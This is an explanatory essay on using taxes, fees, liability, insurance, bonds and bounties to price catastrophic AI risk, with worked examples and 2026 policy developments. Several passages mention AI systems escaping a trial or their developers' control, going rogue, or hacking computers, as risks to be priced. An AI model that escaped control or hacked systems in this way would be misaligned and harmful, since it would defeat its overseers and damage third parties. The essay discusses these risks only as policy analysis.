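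The economist Robin Hanson wanted to limit juries' discretion with a fixed rule, which he called foom liability, after the slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. A court would count how many warning signs from a list were present in an accident, then multiply the harm by a fixed number raised to that power. If the number were two and five signs were present, damages would be 32 times the harm. Weil thought this rule would be less precise than it looks, because a system may be only partly self-improving and the number of signs may not reflect the risk.

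Existing law is a further obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional due process limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be acceptable, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks courts are unlikely to change this on their own. The legal scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should depend on how often wrongdoers escape paying rather than on malice, but courts haven't followed them. A state could change the rule by statute. That would give developers fair warning, which might satisfy the Constitution.

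Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax but prefers lawsuits for AI. Victims will often be able to trace an AI harm to one system, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one car. Two systems of the same size can also carry very different risks, unlike two tonnes of carbon dioxide. He adds that if officials could measure a system's risk before its release, they could just decide whether to allow it. But a tax, unlike that decision, would make the developer reduce the risk below the permitted level. A tax also works when no warning comes, and a lawsuit can do little about a foreign developer or a state that takes over its own laboratories.

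### A fee for each training run

The United States has already charged companies in advance for a catastrophic risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plants had to buy private insurance, the government promised to cover a further $500 million of damage, and the law capped the operator's liability. In return for the government's cover, operators paid an indemnity fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, so a reactor of three million kilowatts owed $90,000. That price would have been fair if the chance of a full $500 million claim was about 1 in 5,600 a year. But a badly run reactor paid the same as a well-run one, so the fee gave operators no reason to be careful.

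Private insurers estimated the risk of nuclear accidents more accurately than the government did. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200. The insurers turned out to be roughly right despite having very little data.

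Cristian Trout, a researcher who works for an AI insurance company, has proposed a version of the indemnity fee for AI that would depend on the risk:

1. A developer must pay a fee for each large training run, and the government takes over liability for disasters that private insurers can't cover.
2. The fee rises with the run's effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. If a developer learns to get the same model from half as many chips, its effective compute stays the same.
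3. Experts, including the developers' own, estimate the risk in a survey that rewards honest answers.
4. The government uses the money to support safety research.

For example, if the experts thought a run carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. If the developer took precautions and the experts halved their estimate as a result, it would save $50 million. Charging the fee wouldn't require a near miss or a court, and adjusting for training methods would stop the tax base from shrinking as those methods improved.

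Weil opposes using Price-Anderson as a model for AI because its liability cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, he argues, whereas AI developers need a reason to discover how to make their systems safe. A fee that reflected the full risk would give them that reason. But once the government has taken over liability, only the fee makes the developer pay for its largest risks, so a fee that is ten times too low makes the incentive ten times too weak.

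### Rewarding experts for honest answers

Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts what share of the other experts will give each answer. There are two scores:

answer score = log₂(actual share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

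prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × log₂(predicted share ÷ actual share)

The answer score rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted, where the group's prediction is the geometric average of individual predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose experts are asked whether a training run carries a risk above 1 in 10,000. On average, they predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do.

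| Expert's answer | Predicted share saying yes | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Yes | 10% | 0.58 | −0.22 | 0.36 |
| No | 30% | −0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| No | 10% | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.41 |

The "yes" answers win although most experts said no, because more of them said yes than the group expected. An expert can't know in advance which answer will be more common than expected, but her own opinion is some evidence. If she has seen evidence that convinced her the risk is high, it has probably convinced some others too, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. She then does best by saying what she thinks, as long as most other experts are honest and she cares only about her score.

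A developer's employees care about their employer's fee as well as their own score. Suppose 50 experts, ten of whom work for the developer, give estimates that average 1 in 10,000, for a fee of $100 million. If those ten report zero risk instead, the average falls by a fifth and the developer saves $20 million. A prize for honest answers would have to be very large to compete with that. The government could use the median, which a few extreme answers move much less, or bar employees from rating their own company. But barring them would exclude the people who know the system best, and drawing on their knowledge is one of the plan's main attractions.

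The experts could also collude without lowering their average score. When the two scores have equal weight, the experts' totals always add up to zero. If they all agree to say "no" and to predict that everyone will, each scores zero, the same as the average under honesty, and the developers pay lower fees. An expert who said "yes" instead could score very well, since her answer would be more common than the others had predicted, so an agreement among strangers would be fragile. It might hold among a few dozen people who hope to be hired by the same companies.

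The method also can't correct honest experts who are wrong, because it compares opinions only with other opinions, not with events. The government's nuclear experts in the 1970s could all have scored well while being wrong by a factor of about 50. Insurers had to pay for their mistakes, which may be one reason their estimate was better.

### Turning the fees into research grants

Trout would let developers influence which safety research the fees support, because they know what research they need. Left alone, each developer would give too little, as rivals share the benefit of any published result. Quadratic funding is meant to solve this. The government tops up private gifts to a project until its total budget equals the square of the sum of their square roots. With three donors giving a, b and c:

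total budget = (√a + √b + √c)²

| Gifts to the project | Total budget | Paid by the government |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $3 million | $3 million | Nothing |
| Three developers give $1 million each | $9 million | $6 million |
| One gives $4 million and another gives $1 million | $9 million | $4 million |

A project gets a lot of public money if several companies want it, but none if only one does. When three developers give equal amounts, another dollar from any of them adds $3 to the budget. This makes up for each company getting only about a third of the benefit.

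The formula is easy to cheat. A developer that split $3 million equally among three subsidiaries, each of which gave its share to the same project, would raise the project's funding from $3 million to $9 million, so the government would have to check who was really paying. Two companies could also agree to support each other's favourite projects.

Even if donors are honest, the formula counts only what the research is worth to developers. Developers bear a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so they will value research that protects everyone else far below its true worth. They may prefer work that makes their products more reliable. The government could also let universities, charities and members of the public donate, but it would then have many more identities to check.

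### Bounties for reporting dangerous work

Hanson has also suggested catching people who break rules in secret through a system he calls fine-insured bounties. Whoever exposes an offence collects the fine, and everyone must carry insurance that pays any fine they incur. Insurers would therefore watch their customers closely and charge more to anyone who seemed likely to offend. Extinction Bounties proposes extending this system to research that risks human extinction.

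The fine has to allow for the offenders who escape. This is the same rule that Polinsky and Shavell proposed for punitive damages:

fine = expected harm ÷ chance of detection

If a secret training run does $1 billion of expected harm and the authorities catch one such run in four, the fine should be $4 billion, so that the developer expects to pay $1 billion. A large bounty for reporting secret runs would make detection more likely, so the fine could be lower. Training a leading model takes many staff and a lot of equipment, and any engineer, intern or supplier involved could become very rich by reporting it.

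The website's author would go further and match the fine to the potential harm from a rogue AI. He suggests that even all the money in the world might be lenient. That confuses expected harm with total harm. If a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a company that is always caught should pay $100 million, so a $1 trillion fine would be 10,000 times too high. No insurer could cover a fine that large, so the scheme would amount to a ban, with prison for anyone who carried on uninsured. The author may want this, since he considers it a crime to put humanity at even slight risk for the sake of research.

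The proposal would also leave the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy", with existing models probably allowed and more powerful ones probably not. But insurers can't price a policy if they don't know what will lead to a fine. The bounties would certainly make secretive work harder, but they might also hinder ordinary safety work, because engineers who suspect one another of collecting evidence may stop writing down their worries. An informer might encourage an offence in order to report it. The bounties seem better suited to enforcing a clear rule, such as a duty to declare every training run above a certain size, than to pricing the risk of the runs that companies declare.

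### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. In an AI version, investors would put money into a protected account for a few years. If a disaster specified in the contract occurred, the account would pay the victims. Otherwise the investors would get their money back with interest. Because the money would already be in the account, it could pay victims even if the developer were insolvent.

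Investors would want a higher return for a greater chance of losing everything. If they care only about their average return:

required return = (1 + safe interest rate) ÷ (1 − chance of a payout) − 1

| Yearly chance of a payout | Required return if safe bonds pay 4% | Extra cost to the developer on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | $11 million |
| 2% | 6.1% | $21 million |
| 5% | 9.5% | $55 million |

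Cautious investors would want more than this. A developer that cut the chance of a payout from 5% to 1% would save about $44 million a year if investors believed it had done so. Investors would probably rely on outside auditors, as they rely on credit rating agencies for ordinary bonds, and there would be similar worries about who pays the auditor.

The contract must also define the disaster that releases the money, called the trigger. It might be a rogue AI agent infecting more than 100,000 computers, as confirmed by an independent body. A measurable trigger avoids years in court, but can miss the harm that actually happens. The World Bank's pandemic bonds did not pay out until the spring of 2020, after Covid-19 had spread around the world.

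A regulator, rather than the developer, would have to choose the trigger and the amount of cover. One version of the idea would let developers write their own triggers, in the hope that investors would demand a higher return if a trigger was too weak. Investors would more likely accept a lower return, because they lose their money when the trigger is met and a weak trigger is almost impossible to meet.

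The bonds can't price extinction, for the reason Mowshowitz gave about Anthropic's shares and bonds. For smaller disasters, investors have to set aside a dollar for each dollar of cover, so a $1 trillion bond is hard to imagine. A bond of a few billion dollars could still be useful, since AI companies struggle to buy that much insurance.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

Many insurers spent 2026 preparing to cover less AI risk. In January, Verisk, which writes standard insurance contracts, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for business liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes their broad definition of generative AI, which covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

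Insurers had to file the exclusions with state regulators before using them, and the 2,369 filings counted by mid-2026 don't show how many customers lost cover. In July, one of the people who wrote Verisk's exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley had already introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

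Exclusions can make insurance more available, because an insurer that can't exclude a risk it doesn't understand may refuse to sell the policy at all. But most existing policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimated that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers who don't know they are covering a risk can't charge for it, so their premiums give nobody a reason to reduce it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, nevertheless urged insurers not to exclude AI and threatened to send its clients elsewhere.

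New companies such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are trying to fill the gap. They often test a model's error rate before insuring it, which amounts to an outside audit. But the policies are small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a fortieth of the punitive damages in Weil's drug trial. The head of Testudo said that the largest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Bloomberg Law noted that some of the new policies also cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, or exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Either condition could rule out cover for the accidents that worry people most.

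Insurers' experience is mostly with harms other than disasters. AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, but most concerned issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination. Trout argues that a lack of past losses needn't stop insurers, because they can test AI systems far more cheaply than nuclear plants. Even a crude premium based on a company's size and activity would discourage some risk, though it wouldn't reward precautions.

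For catastrophes, he suggests that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each company would pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to inspect the other companies, as nuclear operators do. Without a mutual, he expects the richest developers to set up their own insurance subsidiaries, which would be unlikely to challenge their parent companies. If the industry didn't cooperate, the government could make insurance compulsory and require insurers to provide it jointly.

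Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to strengthen the insurance market, mainly to help businesses adopt AI faster rather than to make developers pay for risk. Government cover would help adoption, but it would weaken the incentive to be safe unless it came with a fee like the one Trout proposes.

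### Liability law in 2026

No American law appears to require AI developers to insure against a catastrophe or pay for one in advance. California has come closest to regulating the risk, with a law that protects whistleblowers and makes large developers report their safeguards. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made it clearer that developers were liable for certain catastrophic harms. Trout thinks this clarity matters because without it, insurers find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety. Cyber insurers, for example, have sometimes had lawyers keep investigators' findings from the hacked company so that nobody could use them to prove negligence.

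Interest in liability grew in the autumn of 2026. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expected fights over who would pay. Members of Congress from both parties proposed bills, and one state made some progress.

| Proposal | Who could have to pay | Status when reported |
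|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Developers, with easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents that hack computers | Announced, October 2026 |
| New Jersey bill A5607 | Chatbot providers, even if they took all reasonable care | Through one committee, October 2026 |

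Trahan's bill deals with people who have no contract with the developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Economists mean the risk to these people when they call AI risk an externality. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

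The Hawley-Murphy bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it failed to add reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The bill also includes criminal penalties, which solve part of the judgment-proof problem because a prison sentence can deter an executive whose company couldn't pay the damages. They don't solve it for a disaster that would leave no court to impose the sentence.

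New Jersey's bill would impose the strict liability that Weil wants, but for injuries to a chatbot's users rather than to third parties. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the state could also seek $5,000 for each violation. That sum doesn't depend on how much worse the accident could have been.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would create duties to test models, report incidents and admit outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could ask a judge to block a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster that was likely to happen soon. The model would have to threaten over $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape. The law firm's description includes no duty to carry insurance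 and no charge for risks below that threshold. But the evaluators' reports could supply much of the evidence that an insurer, a jury or a tax office would need to set a price.

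## Whether a price would change what developers do

Even if a government sets the right tax and collects it in time, the tax only helps if it leads developers to make better decisions. Two teams of economists have studied whether it would, using formal models of AI regulation. One found that taxes generally fail, and the other that they can work perfectly if the government can tailor them.

### A developer who thinks the regulator is wrong

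*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer who can sell an AI system in two periods. Each extra user adds to the harm everyone else suffers. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited number of people. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, neither can persuade the other, and the regulator can't see what the developer believes.

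In a simplified version, a full release earns $1 billion per period. If the system is dangerous, it does $4 billion of harm per period, and if it's safe, it does none. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it's dangerous, so it expects $2 billion of harm per period. The developer thinks the chance is 10%, so it expects $400 million.

Suppose the government taxes harm after it happens. The developer expects to pay $400 million in tax and earn $1 billion, so it releases the system to everyone at once. This tax would work perfectly if the government and the developer agreed about the risk, but the developer bases its decision on its own estimate.

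The government could instead charge $2 billion in advance for a full release, and proportionally less for a smaller one. The developer then runs a trial first, but probably one of the wrong size. Suppose the chance that a trial reveals the truth is the square root of the share of users who take part, so a trial on 25% of users has a 50% chance. If *s* is that share, *p* is the probability the developer gives to the system being safe, and *c* is the tax on a full release minus the revenue from it, the developer maximises:

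expected profit = p√s − cs

The first part is the chance of learning that the system is safe, and so earning $1 billion in the second period. The second part is the cost of the trial. The best trial size is (p ÷ 2c)², so a developer runs a larger trial when it is more confident of learning that the system is safe.

| Tax on a full release | Trial if the developer sees a 50% risk | Trial if it sees a 10% risk |
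|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 6% of users | 20% of users |
| $2.5 billion | 3% | 9% |
| $2.8 billion | 2% | 6% |

The regulator estimates that the best trial would include 6% of users. No single tax rate would lead both optimistic and pessimistic developers to choose a trial of that size. The regulator would have to charge optimists $2.8 billion and pessimists $2 billion, and every developer would then claim to be a pessimist to pay less.

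Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first allows either a full release or a trial of limited size. After seeing the results, it allows a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the example, both kinds of developer would use the full 6% they are allowed, so the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

The proof shows that a simple tax does worse than the rule, but it doesn't show that the gap is large. In the example, the ideal trial is worth about $62 million to society by the regulator's estimate. If both kinds of developer are equally common, a $2.5 billion tax achieves $58 million on average, and the standard $2 billion tax achieves about $42 million. A well-chosen tax could therefore be almost as good as the rule.

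The comparison also assumes the regulator is right. If the true risk is 10%, an immediate release brings $600 million more benefit than harm in the first period, and the 6% limit forgoes most of that. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two largely agree.

Developers are not always the optimists, either. Amodei, for example, gives a high estimate of the risk from AI. But a developer can be pessimistic about AI in general and still too optimistic about its own model.

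The model fits fraud and false information better than catastrophe, because it assumes that a trial on 6% of users does 6% of the harm a full release would do. A system that could escape from a trial might do all of that harm. If a release can't be reversed, the only choice in the model is whether to allow it or forbid it.

Developers sometimes run trials without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. Their model predicts that developers will run such trials but will tend to make them larger than would be best for society.

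### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster is possible. Each year without one makes it less likely that one could happen, so waiting provides information. If a disaster does strike, some sectors that have adopted the technology will be unable to switch back.

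In the paper's numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The least harmful sectors should adopt the technology first, and the rest should follow as the risk falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

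If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is this slow because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses relatively little.

Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax on each sector can correct this. As a share of the sector's output, the tax is:

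tax = μ × λ × η × (damage to society − damage to the company) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

- μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster.
- λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the chance that the sector can't return to the old technology.
- Both kinds of damage are multiples of the sector's output.

With the paper's figures of 20% for μ, 5% for λ and 50% for η, a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, a sector that ignores damage worth twice its output would initially owe 71% of its output in tax. After 20 years without such damage, it would owe 30%. If growth were 3.8%, the initial tax would be 500% of output, because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate would be a seventh as large. A tax this sensitive to a long-term growth forecast would be hard to defend in practice.

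A uniform tax usually can't produce the right order of adoption. Suppose an AI disaster on social media would cost society four times the sector's output, but cost the companies only an amount equal to that output. In hospitals, a disaster would cost society twice the sector's output and cost the hospitals one and a half times it. Hospitals should adopt AI first because they endanger society less. But under any uniform tax, social media companies adopt it first because they have less to lose. A uniform tax can produce the right order only if the sectors that endanger society most also have the most to lose themselves.

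When they don't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They find that combining the ban with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone.

Taxes do better in this model because everyone agrees on the probability of disaster, and learning happens at the same speed whatever companies do. A company's decision is wrong only because it ignores some of the damage, and the tax adds that damage to its costs. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the tax must also produce a trial of the right size and correct for each developer's belief, which the regulator can't see. They show that an adjusted tax would work in their model too if these beliefs were public.

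Neither account of learning fits advanced AI very well. Twenty years without a disaster would offer little reassurance, because AI systems keep changing and a safe record with weak systems is little evidence that much stronger ones are safe. Sector taxes also apply to the use of AI, so they would do nothing about a laboratory whose most dangerous work happens before any sector adopts the result.

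### A price or a limit

A government that wants less of something can charge for it or limit it. If the government knew everything, either would work. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which is better when companies know their own costs and the government doesn't. An earlier version of the paper on AI, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), summarises his condition: limits are better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. In pollution terms, this means that a limit is better if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the cost of cutting another unit. When both rise in straight lines, the rule is:

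advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures how far the government tends to be wrong about companies' costs, c is how fast the cost of each further cut rises, and h is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises. If the government's error is $20 million per unit in either direction and c is $2 million, a price is better than a limit by $100 million when each unit does the same harm (h = 0), but a limit is better by $200 million when h is $6 million.

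A harm that jumps at a threshold is an extreme case. Suppose a training run is harmless up to 100 units of computing power, but any larger run adds $50 billion of expected harm. The government thinks the hundredth unit is worth $100 million to the developer, and that each further unit is worth $2 million less than the one before. It could be wrong by $20 million either way.

| Policy | Run if computing power is worth less than expected | Run if it is worth more | Largest loss to society |
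|---|---|---|---|
| Charge $100 million per unit | 90 units | 110 units | $48.9 billion |
| Charge $120 million per unit | 80 units | 100 units | $2 billion |
| Limit runs to 100 units | 100 units | 100 units | None |

The limit works much better here, but only because the government knows where the threshold is. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1,000 units, each extra unit would add a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million, to the expected harm. A charge of $50 million per unit would then be exactly right, and a limit of 100 units would be a guess. So a sudden jump in harm is a good argument for a limit only when people know roughly where the jump is, and nobody knows that for AI.

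Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building uncontrollable AI, calls for hard limits on the computing power that goes into a model, partly because each side in a race needs to check that its rivals are complying, and a fixed limit is easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This rule also acts as a limit, and it applies to work that earns no revenue for the government to tax.

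Tradable permits combine a limit with a price, because the government caps total use and companies buy and sell the right to part of it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for computing power, weighted by risk so that safer developers need fewer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes trading, but mainly to make AI more efficient and help smaller companies and academics.

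Trading permits has a weakness for catastrophic risk that it doesn't have for carbon. If ten developers each hold permits for 50 units, one could buy 60 more from the others and train a 110-unit model. The total wouldn't change, but that developer would cross the dangerous threshold in the example above. The government would need a separate limit on each training run.

### The case for prices

Masur and Posner think taxes are usually better than direct orders, though they don't claim that taxes always beat tradable permits. One of their reasons is that a regulator can only order a company to use safety measures that exist, while a tax also rewards the company for inventing new ones. This is especially relevant to very powerful AI, where rewarding invention could matter more than enforcing today's methods.

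Their main argument is that American regulators could already tax many kinds of harm but choose not to. They read laws such as the Clean Air Act as giving agencies at least plausible authority to set Pigouvian taxes. They suggest that most agencies believe only Congress can tax. Their best example of a real Pigouvian tax is the one Congress passed in 1989 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with higher rates for more damaging ones.

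Masur and Posner consider several other explanations for the lack of Pigouvian taxes. Companies that make a particular filter will lobby for an order to install it, because the order creates business for them. Existing companies may also like strict rules that keep new competitors out. The right dislikes taxes, the left dislikes putting a price on life and nature, and officials who try something unusual risk being blamed if it fails. Masur and Posner think that none of this justifies avoiding taxes, and that the president could tell agencies to use them.

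So the rarity of Pigouvian taxes isn't good evidence that they don't work. But Masur and Posner's argument about existing powers is hard to apply to AI. No American law as broad as the Clean Air Act appears to cover catastrophic AI risk, so Congress would probably have to act first. The political obstacles might also be worse, because a tax on safety risk would have few obvious beneficiaries to lobby for it.

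### A tax in one country

A tax may slow the companies that pay it without slowing the race. Suppose there are two leading laboratories, and only one is in a country that taxes risk. Each can hurry or wait. The table shows what each gains, in billions of dollars, if the taxed laboratory owes $4 billion for hurrying. It covers two possible foreign rivals, an ambitious one that wants to win and a wary one that hurries only because it's afraid of falling behind.

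| Taxed laboratory | Foreign laboratory | Taxed laboratory's gain before tax | After tax | Ambitious rival's gain | Wary rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Waits | Hurries | 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Hurries | Waits | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Without the tax, the first laboratory does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and each gains 4. With the tax, the first laboratory does better by waiting. An ambitious rival still hurries, because it gains 10 by hurrying alone and 8 by waiting. A wary rival would gain only 7 by hurrying alone, so it waits too, and the tax in one country stops the race in both.

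If both countries charge the tax, even an ambitious rival waits. Both laboratories then gain 8 instead of 4, and neither government collects anything. But if the tax is only $1 billion, the first laboratory still does better by hurrying, so it pays the tax and nothing else changes.

The result therefore depends on why foreign laboratories are hurrying. If their governments come to believe that the winner of the race would lose control of its own AI, even an ambitious rival might become cautious, and a tax on one side might help persuade the other that slowing down is safe. If those governments don't believe the winner would lose control, the tax gives their laboratories a lead.

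A tax can also push work abroad. Suppose it removes 100 units of risky work at home and 60 of them reappear in another country. Total risk falls if the foreign work is equally dangerous, but rises if each unit is more than 1.67 times as dangerous, perhaps because the new laboratory has weaker security. A country considering a tax should therefore consider where the work would go as well as how much would leave.

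*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Western companies are putting staff and money into compliance while Chinese rivals face no comparable burden at home. It is mainly about rules such as the European Union's competition law for large platforms, not a tax on risk. Even if Chinese companies do gain customers, the most dangerous research wouldn't necessarily move to China, because a leading American laboratory depends on staff, investors and chips that it couldn't easily take there.

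Moving to a friendly country with cheap electricity is more realistic, and governments have reasons to encourage it. A small country could gain jobs and data centers by staying out of a tax agreement while the rest of the world bore most of the added risk. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes strategic behavior by countries and companies in the competition over AI rules as an overlooked subject.

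*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying AI that far surpasses humans from 2030 to 2040. A tax that both governments charged would require less trust than a ban if each could see the other's bills being paid. But they would still have to check that no large training runs were missing from those bills.

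### What profit taxes teach about avoidance

Technology companies have often avoided tax by moving profits to low-tax countries without moving much of their business. A company can transfer its software rights to a subsidiary in one of these countries, then have its other branches pay that subsidiary to use the software. In 2016 the European Commission found that Apple had paid an effective tax rate of 0.005% on the profits of one Irish subsidiary in 2014. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion, and the European Union's highest court upheld the order in 2024.

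A tax on the computing power used for training would be harder to avoid by moving assets abroad than a tax on profits, because a data center is much harder to move than a software licence. A developer can't train a model in Virginia and report the computing in Bermuda. It could build its next data center elsewhere, but that would take longer than signing a contract, and officials would be more likely to notice.

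The global minimum tax shows how countries can give companies less reason to move to avoid a tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays only 5% in one country, its home country can collect the other 10%. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven then has less reason to offer a low rate, since another government gets the difference.

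Countries could do the same for AI. If they agreed on a minimum charge of $100 million for a certain training run and the country where it took place charged only $20 million, the countries where the developer sold the model could collect the other $80 million. The developer could avoid this only by giving up those customers. But a laboratory that kept the model for its own research would have no sales to tax, and a government that wanted the model for military use might not care.

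The minimum tax also shows how much an international tax depends on the largest countries. After objections from the United States, the participating countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main rules for topping up a group's tax to the minimum. Countries can still tax profits earned within their borders up to the minimum. A similar exemption from an AI risk tax would cover many of the leading developers.

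### A fee for cooperating

An unsigned paper, *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary charge that wouldn't need a world government. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as humans at most tasks.) A matchmaker would help rival laboratories share computing power, data and discoveries. Because this cooperation would speed up their work and add risk, the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the added expected harm. It would spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

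For example, sharing might be worth $2 billion to two laboratories, but negotiating and policing a deal themselves would cost $2.5 billion, so they don't share. The matchmaker can arrange the deal for almost nothing. If the deal adds $500 million of expected harm, the matchmaker charges them that amount, and they keep $1.5 billion between them. A laboratory that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

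The paper builds on a 2025 model of the AI race by D. Tan. That model can have a range of conditions, called the Suicide Region, in which each laboratory has a reason to race even though the expected result is worse than not building the system. The paper argues that a growing research fund would make AI safer until this range disappeared. It gives a formal proof, but the proof assumes a steady flow of deals and research that makes AI safer without making it much more capable.

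The paper finds that arranging more deals doesn't help if too much of the research also speeds up AI. It therefore proposes funding only projects with a low measured correlation with general capabilities, though it says there is no accepted way to measure this for some kinds of safety research. It also says that a sudden breakthrough could arrive before the fund had done its work, and that government programmes could ignore the matchmaker.

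A more basic problem is that the fee applies only to cooperation, so a laboratory racing alone pays nothing. Most of the deals wouldn't happen without the matchmaker, so it would be creating the risk it charges for. Arranging them is worthwhile only if the research funded by the fee removes more risk than the deals add. If a dollar of research prevented only 40 cents of harm, as Jones's baseline seems to imply, the $500 million fee would prevent $200 million of harm, leaving a net increase of $300 million in expected harm. The matchmaker would also have a conflict of interest, because it is meant to make AI safer but would depend for its income on deals that speed AI up.

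The idea appears to have had almost no outside review. A forum post, *Cap and trade question AI 2040*, defends it against tradable permits, arguing that strict limits will drive determined developers into secret laboratories, while a matchmaker gives them a reason to work openly. It relies on the Laffer curve, the claim that raising a tax rate beyond a certain point reduces revenue. A commenter objected that high taxes may lead people to work less rather than hide, so secret laboratories aren't inevitable. The exchange didn't test the paper's mathematics or its assumptions about what laboratories would gain from sharing.

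### Whether rich companies would just pay

Leading developers can afford large bills. The $100 million fee in the example based on Trout's plan would be less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. A 1% charge on the biggest technology companies' 2026 data center spending would raise about $7 billion but probably wouldn't stop many projects.

However, a company that can afford a tax still has reason to reduce it. If a $50 million precaution would save $100 million in tax, a rich company has as much reason to take it as a poor one. A tax is just another cost when the company can't reduce it, either because the government charges a flat sum or because nobody knows how to make the work safer. The company then pays as long as the project is worth more than the tax, which can be the right result, as it was for the first two furnaces.

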